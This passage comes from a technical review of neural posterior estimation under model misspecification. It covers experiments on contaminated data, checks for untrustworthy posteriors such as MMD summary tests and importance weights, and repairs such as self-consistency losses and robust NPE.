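Here θ₁ is the logarithm of the growth rate, e_t is random noise, and θ₂ converts population size into an expected count. In one test the true θ₂ was 25, but fewer than one draw in 250 from the prior was that large, so the training set of 1,000 simulations would contain about four such cases. The NPE posterior did not include 25. An exact posterior based on 100 series of 100 counts each would almost certainly lie close to 25, so the error came from the network here too. This is the problem of rare observations from the previous section, made worse by a small training set.

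### The choice of summaries

Schmitt and colleagues also changed the variance of the readings and, in a separate test, replaced some readings with draws from a scaled beta distribution. The difference between NPE and the exact posterior mean grew clearly when the summary network had four outputs, but hardly grew when it had two, the minimum needed to estimate two means.

Cannon and colleagues similarly found that every method did worse on the Gaussian task when given the mean and standard deviation than when given the 100 raw readings. The mean alone contains all the information about θ, but a network probably learns to ignore the standard deviation only at values like those in its training data, as in the earlier weighing example.

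Schmitt and colleagues suggest a trade-off between detecting a wrong model and limiting the damage it does. Using fewer summaries limits the damage, but the two additional outputs allowed them to detect that the data were unusual. The hidden standard deviation in the Gaussian task does not harm the estimate of the mean, but a user would probably want to know about it.

### Cases where the model is at fault

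As in the weighing example, a network can match the nominal posterior and still mislead its user. One of the experiments by Ward and colleagues appears to be almost entirely of this kind. The task has ten unknown means, each with an N(0, 0.1) prior, and one noisy measurement y of each. The assumed noise variance is 0.1, but the real noise variance is 0.2. Under the assumed model, the posterior for each mean is N(y/2, 0.05). The actual mean squared error of this estimate is

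average of (y/2 − θ)² = (0.1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.075

This is 0.75 in units of the prior variance. The error Ward and colleagues measured for NPE was also 0.75, as one would expect if the network had reproduced the nominal posterior accurately. The network did not have to extrapolate far, since the variance of each measurement was 0.3, compared with 0.2 in the training data.

An analyst who knew the real noise variance would estimate θ by y/3, with a mean squared error of 0.67. The nominal posterior's centre is only slightly worse, with a mean squared error of 0.75. The main problem is that the posterior is too narrow. Its variance is 0.5, and its 90% intervals contain the true value about 82% of the time. A better network or more simulations could not fix this, because the network already gives the answer that the assumed model implies.

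### Reaction times with lapses of attention

Contaminated data can distort both the model's posterior and the network's approximation of it. Schmitt and colleagues studied this with the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain reaction times in two-choice tasks. In the model, evidence accumulates as a random walk with a drift until it reaches a threshold. The reaction time is the time this takes plus a non-decision time t₀, which covers everything else, such as pressing a key. The five unknowns are a drift and a threshold for each of two experimental conditions, and t₀.

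They simulated 100 datasets from the model and then replaced 10% of the reaction times with contaminants. Fast contaminants, which imitate guesses, lay between 0.1 and the 10th percentile of the original times. Slow contaminants, which imitate mind wandering, lay between the 75th percentile and 10. A mixed version used half of each. For each dataset, they compared 4,000 draws from NPE with 4,000 from Stan, an MCMC program, run on the same contaminated data and model. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples that approaches zero when both come from the same distribution.

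| Contamination | Distance between NPE and Stan (median) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.56 |
| 10% slow | 0.55 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 5% fast and 5% slow | 1.90 | 0.83 to 3.18 |
| 10% fast | 2.66 | 1.44 to 3.40 |

Without contamination, the two posteriors matched almost perfectly. Slow responses roughly doubled the median distance between them, although the interval overlaps considerably with the one for clean data. Fast guesses increased the median distance more than tenfold.

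The difference probably arises because fast guesses drastically change the exact posterior. In the model, no response can be quicker than the non-decision time, so the exact posterior gives zero probability to any t₀ above the fastest recorded time. A single guess near 0.1 forces t₀ below that value, even if the other responses fit a larger t₀ better. The network compresses the whole dataset into ten learned summaries and was not trained on datasets with such guesses, so nothing in its training would make its posterior shift as abruptly.

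If this is what happened, Stan's posterior was shifted much too far towards small values of t₀, and the large distance in the last row doesn't show that NPE was further from the truth. NPE might even have been closer. Schmitt and colleagues do not compare either method with the true parameters in this test, and the MMD combines errors of location and width in one number. Their table is good evidence that the network departs from Bayes' rule on contaminated data, but it doesn't show which of the two answers a psychologist should use.

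### Posteriors outside the prior

Huang and colleagues contaminated data from the Ricker model. Most series came from the model with the true values θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 10, but 10% or 20% came from a version with θ₂ = 100, outside the prior's range of 0 to 20. At both levels of contamination, the NPE posterior moved away from the true values, and in their examples it extended beyond the limits of the prior.

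An exact posterior assigns no probability outside the prior's limits, because it is proportional to the prior, which is zero there. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) can assign probability outside them, because its normalizing flow can put probability anywhere. The flow learns the limits only from the training pairs, so nothing enforces them on unfamiliar data.

The nominal posterior would probably have been misleading as well. With 10% contamination, the average count is what the model would produce at θ₂ = 19, and with 20%, at θ₂ = 28. Exact inference would therefore tend to push θ₂ towards its upper limit of 20, about twice the true value. A user would be less likely to notice this error than a posterior outside the prior's range, which is obviously wrong, but a posterior pressed against the limit at least suggests that the model doesn't fit the data.

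Huang and colleagues used 100 runs for each setting and scored the posteriors against the true parameters. They repeated the experiment with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a value that starts at 10 drifts towards a long-run level, here about 2.7. The contaminating series had the opposite sign in the drift, so they moved away from that level. By the last of 25 steps, series from the true process average near 3, while the contaminating series average above 80. NPE again had larger errors in parameters and predictions than a version whose training discouraged summaries that the model could not match.

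### Small changes to complex simulators

The deviations in two other experiments by Ward and colleagues look much milder. One experiment models an epidemic over 365 days. To imitate reporting delays, the researchers reduced weekend infection counts by 5% and added the missing cases to the following Monday. The network received six summaries, including the average, the peak and the correlation between successive days. The other experiment models tumour growth, with unknown rates that determine the total number of cells, the number of tumour centres and the number of cancer cells around each centre. The researchers removed cancer cells from the middle of about three quarters of the tumours, as happens when tissue there dies.

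The table gives mean squared errors against the true parameters, in units of the prior variance, over 1,000 observations. Always reporting the prior mean would give an error of about 1.

| Experiment | Parameter | Error of NPE's posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Infection rate | 1.10 |
| Epidemic | Recovery rate | 0.59 |
| Tumour | Total cells | 0.12 |
| Tumour | Tumour centres | 1.10 |
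| Tumour | Cancer cells per centre | 1.92 |

For three of the five parameters, NPE's estimate was worse on average than the prior mean. Delaying a small share of the reports by a day or two made the network's estimate of the infection rate useless. Most summaries hardly change when cases move from Saturday to Monday. But the model's daily counts change smoothly, so even a 5% dip every weekend lowers the correlation between successive days far below anything in the training data. Ward and colleagues identified this correlation as the only clearly misspecified summary in their example.

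Their abstract calls NPE's posteriors "misleading and erratic", and the examples they plot are indeed erratic. The epidemic posterior was much wider than the one from their robust method, while the tumour posterior was overconfident, with little probability on the true parameters. Misspecification therefore does not always make a network's posterior too narrow, although over all the observations NPE's intervals were less conservative than those of the two methods that allowed for errors in the data. With the same simulators and unaltered data, NPE was well calibrated.

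Neither simulator has a likelihood that is easy to compute, so we can't use the nominal posterior to determine how much of each error comes from the model and how much from the network. In the tumour experiment, the model probably causes part of the error. A tumour with cells removed from its core looks much like one that had fewer cancer cells in the first place, so exact inference could make the same mistake. In the epidemic experiment, the change mainly affects one summary statistic, and the error more likely comes from how the network responds to that change.

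Schmitt and colleagues produced larger shifts with images. Their simulator is a trained network that turns a digit and 20 numbers describing handwriting style into a picture, and NPE estimates those 20 numbers from the picture. They trained NPE on the digits 0 to 4, with styles from half the usual range. On images like those in training, NPE's root mean squared error against the true style numbers was 0.11. The error rose to 0.42 for more extreme styles and to between 0.75 and 0.99 for the digits 5 to 9.

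A second version of the experiment also gave the network the correct label for each digit. This raised the error for extreme styles to 0.90 and increased it for four of the five new digits. The network was trained only on digits 0 to 4, so unfamiliar labels may have contributed to the errors on new digits, but they can't explain the result for extreme styles, where all the labels were familiar. The experiment does not establish why correct labels made the network less reliable on unfamiliar data.

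The paper also lists a bias for each condition, but readers cannot combine it with the root mean squared error to work out how much of the error was constant. For the digit 6 in the second version, the bias is 1.37 and the root mean squared error is 1.22. The average of a set of errors cannot exceed their root mean square, so the two numbers must summarize the errors differently.

### Real measurements

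With real data there is usually no true parameter to compare with, and often no exact posterior either, so researchers have to judge a posterior by its predictions. Huang and colleagues did this with the Turin model, which engineers use to simulate how a radio signal arrives at a receiver. Its four parameters control when the signal starts, how quickly its power decays, how often new echoes arrive and how strong the background noise is. The data were 100 measured signals with 801 points each. The model is known to be wrong for these data because the measurements are not independent of one another. The measured signals also have several peaks that the fitted model did not reproduce.

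The distance (MMD) between the measured signals and signals simulated from the NPE posterior was 0.11. For a network trained to use summaries that the model could match, the distance was 0.03. Both used the same simulator, so NPE missed parameter values that fitted the data much better. In the 2026 work on neural summary statistics discussed earlier, refining a network's posterior with ABC also greatly improved its predictions for a misspecified radio model.

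NPE's answer gave poor predictions in these comparisons, but it may still have been close to the nominal posterior. That posterior favours parameters with low KL divergence, which need not be the ones that give the smallest MMD. Without an MCMC run on the same signals, the error could come from either the network or the model. Huang and colleagues also cite a case of wildly inaccurate posteriors in biophysics, in experiments that measure the forces on single molecules.

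Schmitt and colleagues removed parts of the simulator in an epidemic model of Covid-19 in Germany, such as the effect of public interventions, and tested whether they could detect the change. Their test found nothing unusual in the real German case counts from March and April 2020, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. This is encouraging for the model, but they did not measure the accuracy of the posterior in either experiment.

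## Detecting an untrustworthy posterior

With real data, a user rarely has the true parameter or an exact posterior to compare with the network's posterior. Any evidence of an error therefore has to come from the observation, the simulator, the network's output or, in some fields, a computable likelihood.

### Confident answers and predictive checks

A network learns both the centre and the width of its posterior from simulated data, so a wrong answer can look as certain as a right one, as with the sensor network that clips its mean. Occasionally an answer is obviously impossible, like the Ricker-model posteriors that extended beyond the prior's limits. But Schmitt and colleagues warn that posteriors under a misspecified model can look legitimate, so diagnostics based on the posterior alone are unreliable.

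The traditional next step is a posterior predictive check. The user draws parameters from the posterior, runs the simulator with each of them, and compares the results with the real observation. A poor match is evidence against the model if inference is exact. But a posterior produced by a network may itself be wrong, so a poor match could be due to either the model or the network.

For the reading of 10, the clipped network's draws produce simulated readings with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The observation is 6.5 standard deviations from that mean, so the check fails. But the exact posterior also fails, because its simulated readings have a mean of 5, which is 4.1 standard deviations from the observation. The user therefore can't tell from the failure alone whether to retrain the network or replace the sensor.

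Passing the check is only weak evidence that the posterior is correct. If a network ignored a reading of 1 and returned the prior, the simulated readings would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so a reading of 1 would look ordinary and the network would pass.

The wrong model can also have the lowest predictive error. Chatha and colleagues simulated small epidemics from a standard model in which people are susceptible, then infected, then recovered. They used NPE to fit five simulators to these data, including the correct one, and computed the mean squared difference between predictions and data. The correct simulator had an error of 0.163. The lowest error, 0.085, came from a simulator in which the risk of infection does not depend on how many people are infectious. Choosing the simulator with the lowest error would have selected that one in 90% of trials and another wrong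 one in the rest. Squared error increases with the spread of the predictions as well as their bias, so it favours simulators whose output varies little.

### The summary-space test

Schmitt and colleagues therefore check the data before they reach the inference network. Their test compares the summaries of real data with those of simulated data, and they prepare for it during training by adding a term to the usual loss:

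loss = average of −log q(θ | summaries) + γ × MMD²(simulated summaries, standard Gaussian)

The second term pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard Gaussian, and γ sets the term's weight. In principle this does not reduce accuracy, because the summary network can reshape its outputs without losing information. Training may become harder, but the experiments showed no loss in posterior quality.

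The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance used earlier to compare NPE with Stan. It relies on a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity that is highest when two points coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart:

MMD² = average k(real, real′) + average k(simulated, simulated′) − 2 × average k(real, simulated)

When both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal in the long run and cancel. If the real summaries lie far from the simulated ones, the last average is close to zero and the MMD is large.

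Take a single summary, a single real dataset and a Gaussian kernel of width 1. If the real summary lies z standard deviations from the centre, the formula gives

MMD² = 1.58 − 1.41 exp(−z²/4)

The MMD is 0.16 even at z = 0, because a single point can't match a whole Gaussian. To learn what values to expect when nothing is wrong, the user simulates many groups of datasets, each group the same size as the real collection, and computes each group's MMD from a large reference set. The alarm threshold is the value that only 5% of the groups exceed. In the example it is 1.04, which corresponds to a summary 1.96 standard deviations from the centre. The sensor reading of 10 is 7.1 standard deviations out and has an MMD of 1.58, so it triggers the alarm.

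The example also shows that the score levels off. A summary 4 standard deviations out scores 1.55, almost as much as one 40 out. Schmitt and colleagues extend the useful range by adding up kernels of several widths. For a single dataset, Kühmichel and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the summaries lie from their average while allowing for their spread and correlations.

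A 5% threshold produces many false alarms when it is applied to many datasets. If a million observations were tested separately each day, about 50,000 would be flagged even if the simulator were perfect.

### What the test catches and what it misses

In a version of the tumour model in which tissue death affected each cell with a probability of 75%, the test detected the change essentially every time. When reaction times were contaminated, the MMD between summaries rose from 0.45 for clean data to 1.18 for slow responses, 2.33 for the mixture and 2.68 for fast guesses. The distance between the NPE and Stan posteriors increased in the same order, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the summary distance can serve as a proxy for the unknown posterior error.

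Their image experiment counts against using it that way. For extreme handwriting styles, the summary distance was 1.59 when the network received only the picture and 0.17 when it also received the digit's label, yet the error was more than twice as large with the label. Among the unfamiliar digits shown without labels, the digit 9 had the largest summary distance and the smallest error. The test detected all these shifts, but the summary distance was a poor guide to the size of the error.

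The blind spot appeared in the experiment with two unknown means and 100 readings. With two summaries, the test detected a wrong prior but missed both a wrong variance and contaminating noise. (One plot's caption describes the noise as detectable, but according to the paper's text, the MMD did not reveal it.) With four summaries, the test detected the wrong variance and the noise but, as described earlier, faults that had barely harmed the posterior now harmed it more.

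Losing the warning therefore matters less than it seems for the network's own error, but it also removes evidence that the model is wrong. Kühmichel and colleagues recommend using at least twice, or even four times, as many summaries as parameters, which favours detection.

Detection also depends on the number of real datasets. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network on their Covid-19 model and tested it on data from three versions of the model, each missing one component. The table shows how often the test flagged the data at a 5% false-alarm rate.

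| Component missing from the simulator | 1 dataset | 2 datasets | 5 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | about 100% |
| Observation process | 78.9% | 80.4% | about 100% |
| Carrier stage of infection | 63.1% | 69.0% | about 100% |

More data can't actually make a missing intervention harder to detect, so the drop in the first row shows that the estimates are rough. With five datasets, the test detected every change almost without fail, but the real German case counts that passed it were a single dataset. If the true epidemic had lacked the model's carrier stage, a test of this power would have missed the difference more than a third of the time. Chatha and colleagues make the related objection that the MMD estimate is noisy without many independent datasets, which a pandemic in a whole population rarely provides.

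Testing several datasets together can also trigger an alarm when the simulator's mechanics are correct, because the threshold assumes that each dataset has its own parameter, drawn from the prior. If the real datasets all come from one patient, their summaries may cluster much more tightly than the simulated ones, and the test can reject the prior even though each dataset is ordinary on its own.

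### Importance weights

When the likelihood is available, the weights that corrected AFIN's output can also show how far a network's posterior departs from the nominal one. For draws θᵢ from q, the weights are:

wᵢ = p(x | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | x)

If q is exact, all the weights are equal. Otherwise, the effective sample size measures how uneven they are:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Five draws with equal weights have an effective sample size of 5. With weights of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 40, so the effective sample size is 10²/40 = 2.5. The sample efficiency is the effective sample size divided by the number of draws, here 2.5/5 = 50%.

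Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) applied importance sampling to 42 black hole mergers in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*. Their network, DINGO, proposed 100,000 parameter sets per event, and they weighted each set using a physical model of the gravitational wave. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one wave model and 4.4% with a slower, more detailed one. Each event took about ten hours with the detailed model, compared with several months for standard samplers.

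Dax and colleagues compared DINGO with a long MCMC run for two events. For one of them, GW151012, the efficiency was 12.5%. Before weighting, the average discrepancy across its parameters was 0.009 nats and the largest was 0.053. Weighting reduced these to 0.0007 and 0.0022. They count anything up to 0.002 as indistinguishable. So at an efficiency of around 10%, the network's raw output can have visible errors and the corrected posterior can still be very good.

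The lowest efficiencies had several causes. Some events contained glitches, brief bursts of noise in the detector. Others had masses near the lower edge of the prior, where the training data ended. One event, with efficiencies of 0.1% and 0.4%, had a glitch and perhaps also a type of motion that neither wave model described well. Adversarial examples also gave low efficiencies. A stretch of data containing a glitch but no signal gave 0.001%, the lowest possible value with 100,000 draws, which occurs when one draw has all the weight.

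That lower limit matters when the network is badly wrong. Blechschmidt and colleagues show that, with unlimited draws, −log(efficiency) is an upper bound on KL(posterior ‖ q). With n draws, the estimate of this bound can never exceed log n, and it tends to be too low because a finite sample misses the rare draws with very large weights. For the clipped network at x = 10, the true divergence is 9 nats and the true efficiency is about 1.5 in 100 million. A user with 1,000 draws would calculate a "bound" of at most 6.9 nats, which is less than the true divergence. The user would still see a warning sign, since a few draws would have nearly all the weight.

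### The self-consistency identity

Bayes' rule can be rearranged so that the evidence p(x) stands alone:

log p(x) = log p(θ) + log p(x | θ) − log p(θ | x)

The left side does not contain θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ. If q is exact, it can replace the posterior in the last term:

log p(θ) + log p(x | θ) − log q(θ | x) = the same number for every θ

For the sensor reading of 10, the exact posterior gives −26.3 at every θ. The clipped network gives −41.3 at θ = 1, −35.3 at θ = 2 and −29.3 at θ = 3. Because these values vary with θ, the network fails the check, and we can see this without computing the exact posterior.

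This expression is the logarithm of the importance weight, so the two checks use the same calculation, but importance sampling evaluates it at draws from q, while the identity can be tested at any θ. Some training methods add a penalty to the loss for violating the identity. If the likelihood cannot be computed, a second network can estimate it, as Kühmichel and colleagues describe. The spread then includes the errors of both networks, and both can be inaccurate on unfamiliar data.

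A network can pass both checks even when it misses a whole region of high probability. In the example of the ball that lands at 13 metres, the low throw and the high lob might each have half the posterior probability. A network that reproduces the low-throw peak perfectly but leaves out the lob then has twice the correct density throughout that peak. All the weights are therefore equal, the efficiency is 100%, and the identity holds at every angle the network draws. The only sign of trouble is an estimate of log p(x) that is 0.69 nats too low, which the user can't recognize without an independent estimate.

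With one unknown, testing the identity at angles drawn from the prior would reveal the missing lobe. With 128 unknowns, draws from the prior would almost never land in the missed region. They would also produce false alarms, since q and the posterior may differ greatly where both are negligible.

Dax and colleagues expect NPE to avoid such gaps, because its KL(p ‖ q) objective heavily penalizes missing probability. This is a good reason for confidence on familiar data, but the objective is an average over simulations, so it guarantees nothing about data with a detector glitch. They also checked whether a different sampler gave higher log evidence, which would suggest a gap. It was slightly higher for both comparison events, by 0.09 and 0.15, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1. When they reweighted that sampler's draws for GW151012, the log evidence agreed with DINGO's to within 0.01. They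 take this as an indication that DINGO had missed nothing, but acknowledge that the two calculations are not fully independent.

### Estimating the evidence directly

In the self-consistency calculation, the spread of the values across θ measures the network's error, while their level estimates log p(x), which measures how probable the data are under the prior and simulator. Simulated sensor readings have an average log p(x) of −1.8, so −26.3 is a clear warning about the reading, even if the network's posterior is exact.

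Neural evidence estimation, the 2026 method of Chatha and colleagues, estimates this level without a likelihood or a posterior. It trains a normalizing flow on simulated datasets alone, so that the flow learns p(x). The user evaluates the flow at the real observation and at many new simulations, and calculates

p-value = share of simulations with lower estimated evidence than the real data

A small p-value means that the simulator rarely produces data as improbable as the observation. The test needs only one observed dataset. The flow can be checked by training a classifier to tell its samples from real simulations. If the classifier does no better than chance, the flow has learned the distribution well where simulations are plentiful. But the flow is also a network trained on simulations, and neither its loss nor the classifier tests the density it assigns to an observation very unlike them.

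In the epidemic experiment, the test had limited power. At a 5% significance level, it rejected the correct simulator in 3.6% of trials. It rejected a simulator with a constant risk of infection in 42.0%, one without recovery in 41.9%, and one with an added incubation stage in 35.1%. It rejected a simulator with waning immunity in only 3.7% of trials, probably because slow waning looks just like no waning over ten time steps.

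Chatha and colleagues also studied a 1971 influenza outbreak on the island of Tristan da Cunha, in which 92 of 273 infected islanders fell ill twice. After correction for multiple tests, all seven simulators passed at the 5% level, including one in which nobody can be infected twice. Comparing the simulators' marginal likelihoods, however, gave strong evidence against that one. A user with several candidate models can therefore learn more from this method than a user who only wants to know whether a single model is adequate.

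The p-value also does not detect data that are too regular, though a two-sided test would. Suppose the laboratory's 100 weighings had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of the assumed 1. Their log density would be about 37 nats higher than that of typical simulated data, so the p-value would be close to 1, even though the simulator would almost never produce such data.

### Disagreement among retrained networks

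Kühmichel and colleagues suggest training several networks and measuring how much their outputs vary, to see how sensitive the results are to the network and its training. They report no experiment, but the idea fits a finding by Cannon and colleagues. On two of their three altered tasks, individual networks differed more from one another as the alterations grew more severe.

Disagreement between networks can warn of an untrustworthy posterior without requiring a likelihood. The user trains perhaps five networks from different random starts, gives them all the real observation, and compares the distances between their posterior means with the widths of the posteriors. The same comparison on held-out simulations shows how much disagreement is normal. The networks are trained only once, and each later observation needs only one quick pass through each network. Disagreement may also reveal adversarial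 perturbations, since attacks on different networks for the same simulator differed greatly.

Agreement among networks is much weaker evidence about whether a posterior can be trusted than disagreement is. Five networks with the same saturating output could all clip their posterior means at 2 and agree perfectly when given a reading of 10, even if the correct mean is higher. Kang and colleagues found that networks often drift towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs. Networks that drift towards the same constant would agree more as the data became less familiar.

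### Wrong model or wrong network

The table applies four checks to the worked examples. The evidence column assumes an accurate estimate of log p(x) for the full data, including all 100 weighings.

| Situation | At fault | Predictive check | Summary-space test | Importance weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor reads 10, network exact | Model | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
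| Sound sensor reads 10, network clips its mean | Network | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Faulty scale, network uses only the mean | Model | Alarm only if it compares variances | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Ball lands at 13 metres, network misses the lob | Network | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Uneven importance weights indicate that the network is wrong, because they measure only how far its output departs from the nominal posterior. Unusual summaries and low evidence indicate unfamiliar data, which can come from a wrong simulator, a wrong prior or a rare result from a correct model. If the summaries are unusual but the weights are nearly equal, the network has probably reproduced the nominal posterior, and the user should question the model. Without a likelihood, the closest substitute for the weights is a comparison of retrained networks, which is informative only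 if they disagree.

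## Repairs and the answer each one aims at

After an alarm, a user can retrain the network, correct its input or change its rule for learning from data. These repairs aim at different answers. For the contaminated weighings, some aim at the nominal posterior, 0.94 ± 0.10, and others at the true deviation of 0.5, so a method that succeeds at one can fail at the other.

### Training on real data without the parameters

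The NPE loss needs the parameter that produced each observation, so it can use only simulated pairs. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, add a second loss that needs only the observation. It uses the self-consistency identity from the previous section, by which

log p(θ) + log p(x | θ) − log q(θ | x)

has the same value at every θ if q is exact. For each real observation, the training program:

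1. draws parameter values (32 in their first experiment) from the network's current posterior;
2. evaluates the expression at each of them;
3. computes the variance of the results;
4. adds that variance, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual NPE loss.

For the sensor network that clips its mean at 2, the expression rises by 6 per unit of θ at a reading of 10, so its variance over the network's posterior is 18. Moving the mean to 4 would cut this variance to 2, and moving it to the correct value of 5 would cut it to zero. This correction would barely lower the NPE loss.

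The new loss has the same target as the old one, the exact posterior. If the expression is constant, q equals prior times likelihood divided by some constant. Since q must integrate to 1, that constant is p(x), so q is the exact posterior. This holds for any x, so the user can train on data the simulator would never produce. In principle, λ therefore affects only the stability of training.

The proof requires the draws to cover the whole posterior. In practice the draws come from the network itself, so training, like the self-consistency check, does not detect peaks that the network misses.

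### How far from the training data it worked

The first test uses the sensor model with ten unknowns instead of one. Mishra and colleagues trained on 1,024 simulated pairs and 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 in every coordinate, then tested on observations centred on values from 0 to 11. Plain NPE failed from 2 onwards, where its posterior collapsed to almost no width. With the added loss, the posterior stayed close to the exact one up to 11. That is nearly 8 standard deviations per coordinate from the centre of the simulated data and 8 from the centre of the unlabelled data.

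About 3% of simulated observations lie at least as far from the centre as an observation of 2 in all ten coordinates, so the small training set probably explains part of plain NPE's failure. The success at 11 may also be partly due to the problem, because the exact posterior mean is a linear function of the data, and networks built from rectified linear units, like this one, tend to extrapolate linearly far from their training data. Training at 3 may not correct the answer at 11 on problems where the correct answer is a nonlinear function of the data.

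As few as four unlabelled observations were enough for a clear improvement. With 100 unknowns, the method still helped, but less. When the unlabelled data were centred on 0, like the simulated data, the method did not give accurate posteriors for observations far from 0.

A second test used real data on annual air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States. The model predicts each year's change from the previous year's change (coefficient β), household debt (γ) and income per head (δ), with an intercept α and noise σ. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the network's posterior and Stan's. This distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

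| Parameter | NPE | Added loss on 4 countries | On 8 countries | On all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| β | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| γ | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| δ | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| log σ | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

The averages cover all 15 countries, including those whose data the network trained on. The last column therefore shows how well the method fits data it has already seen, much like per-instance refinement of an encoder. If the eight training countries in the fourth column matched Stan as closely as those in the last column, the other seven would have an average distance of about 0.11 for β, better than NPE's 0.16, but about 0.35 for log σ, no better than NPE's 0.30. A few badly fitted countries may dominate these averages. Still, the real data give much weaker evidence of improvement on unseen observations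 than the first test does.

The method needs a prior and likelihood that a computer can evaluate. If a second network learns the likelihood, the identity alone is no longer enough, because a posterior network that always returns the prior satisfies it when paired with a likelihood network that returns a constant. When both networks were also trained on simulations, the method still beat plain NPE in the first test, but its posteriors had the wrong width. The method also needs a network whose density is quick to compute, which makes flow matching impractical.

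The added loss has the same optimum as the original loss, so it does not trade accuracy for robustness when the simulator is right. But if the sensor is faulty, that optimum is wrong, and training towards it can move the clipped network's answer further from the truth.

### Updating the network as data arrive

Real data often arrive in batches. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner, 2026) trains a network on simulations, then fine-tunes it on one dataset after another, using only the self-consistency loss. In a linear regression with nine real datasets and one simulated one, fine-tuning on each new dataset made the network's answers for earlier ones worse. By the end, the network was worse than one trained only on simulations.

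The best remedy was to keep a small sample from each earlier dataset and include it in later training. One subset of 100 observations per dataset was enough. The exact posterior remains the target, because this only adds observations to the same loss. The alternative, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier datasets. It avoids storing old data, which may be private, but in the regression it was only slightly better than simulation training.

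Forgetting depended on how much the datasets differed. It was severe in the regression and the air traffic data, but did not appear across eight sets of reaction times, which had similar accuracy and average speed. A laboratory that keeps running the same experiment may therefore not need either remedy.

### Modelling the error in the data

Ward and colleagues aim at the true parameter instead. They treat the observed summaries y as a corrupted version of clean summaries x that the simulator could have produced. Their method, robust neural posterior estimation (RNPE), has four steps:

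1. Train an ordinary NPE network on simulations.
2. Train a second network to learn the density of simulated summaries, q(x).
3. Use MCMC to draw clean summaries with probability proportional to p(y | x) q(x), where p(y | x) is an assumed error model.
4. Pass each clean summary through the NPE network and pool the resulting parameter draws.

The error model treats each summary separately, after scaling it to a standard deviation of 1. With probability one half, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the summary is essentially correct. Otherwise, the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which puts half its probability within 0.25 of zero but has very long tails. The user can also identify which summaries the simulator cannot match from the fraction of draws in which each one needs the Cauchy error.

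Suppose the contaminated weighings are summarized by their mean, 0.95, and their variance, 2.8. The simulator almost never produces a variance far from 1, so the method attributes the excess to error and restores a value near 1. The inference network then no longer has to extrapolate. But a mean of 0.95 is ordinary, so nothing identifies it as wrong. If both networks are accurate, the posterior has a median of about 0.92. The true value, 0.5, is at roughly the tenth percentile of this posterior, whereas it is more than four standard deviations from the mean of the nominal posterior. The improvement comes almost entirely from the error model, which allows for error in every summary, whatever its value, and so gives the posterior long tails.

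Ward and colleagues compared this method with plain NPE and with a simpler version that adds noise from the error model to the simulations before training NPE. The table gives mean squared errors against the true parameters, in units of the prior variance.

| Experiment | Parameter | NPE | Noisy simulations | RNPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, two summaries | Mean | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Ten noisy measurements | Average of ten means | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
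| Epidemic | Infection rate | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Epidemic | Recovery rate | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Tumour | Total cells | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Tumour | Tumour centres | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Tumour | Cancer cells per centre | 1.92 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The method works best on the epidemic example, because the reporting delays mainly distort one summary and leave the others usable. In the first row, an error of 0.02 still means a typical miss of about 0.7 in the original units, five times the typical miss of the nominal posterior's mean. Uncertainty about whether the sample mean is reliable pulls the estimate towards the centre of the prior, which could account for most of this miss.

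When the simulator was correct, RNPE's posteriors were slightly too wide, and plain NPE put a little more probability on the true parameters. RNPE's main drawback is computation, since each new observation needs its own MCMC run (120,000 steps in these experiments). The NPE network is reusable, so a user can try another error model without retraining, or drop the error model if the data look ordinary. Training on noisy simulations keeps inference fast but requires a new network for each error model.

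### Dropping what the simulator cannot match

Huang and colleagues change the summaries instead. They train the summary and inference networks together on

NPE loss + λ × MMD²(simulated summaries, observed summary)

The second term penalizes summaries on which the real data look unusual. Setting λ = 0 gives plain NPE. If λ is very large, the summary network gives every dataset the same summary, so the inference network can only return the prior. This happened in their tests at λ = 1,000. The test by Schmitt and colleagues uses the same distance to detect unusual data, but training with this penalty hides the discrepancy. A user who wants both should therefore run the test first, on a network trained without the penalty.

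The table gives the root mean squared distance of posterior draws from the true parameters, averaged over 100 runs on contaminated data.

| | No contamination | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ricker population model** | | | |
| NPE | 2.16 | 7.86 | 11.2 |
| RNPE | 3.27 | 5.51 | 7.14 |
| NPE with robust summaries | 2.18 | 2.19 | 4.66 |
| **Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process** | | | |
| NPE | 0.79 | 1.26 | 2.59 |
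| RNPE | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| NPE with robust summaries | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

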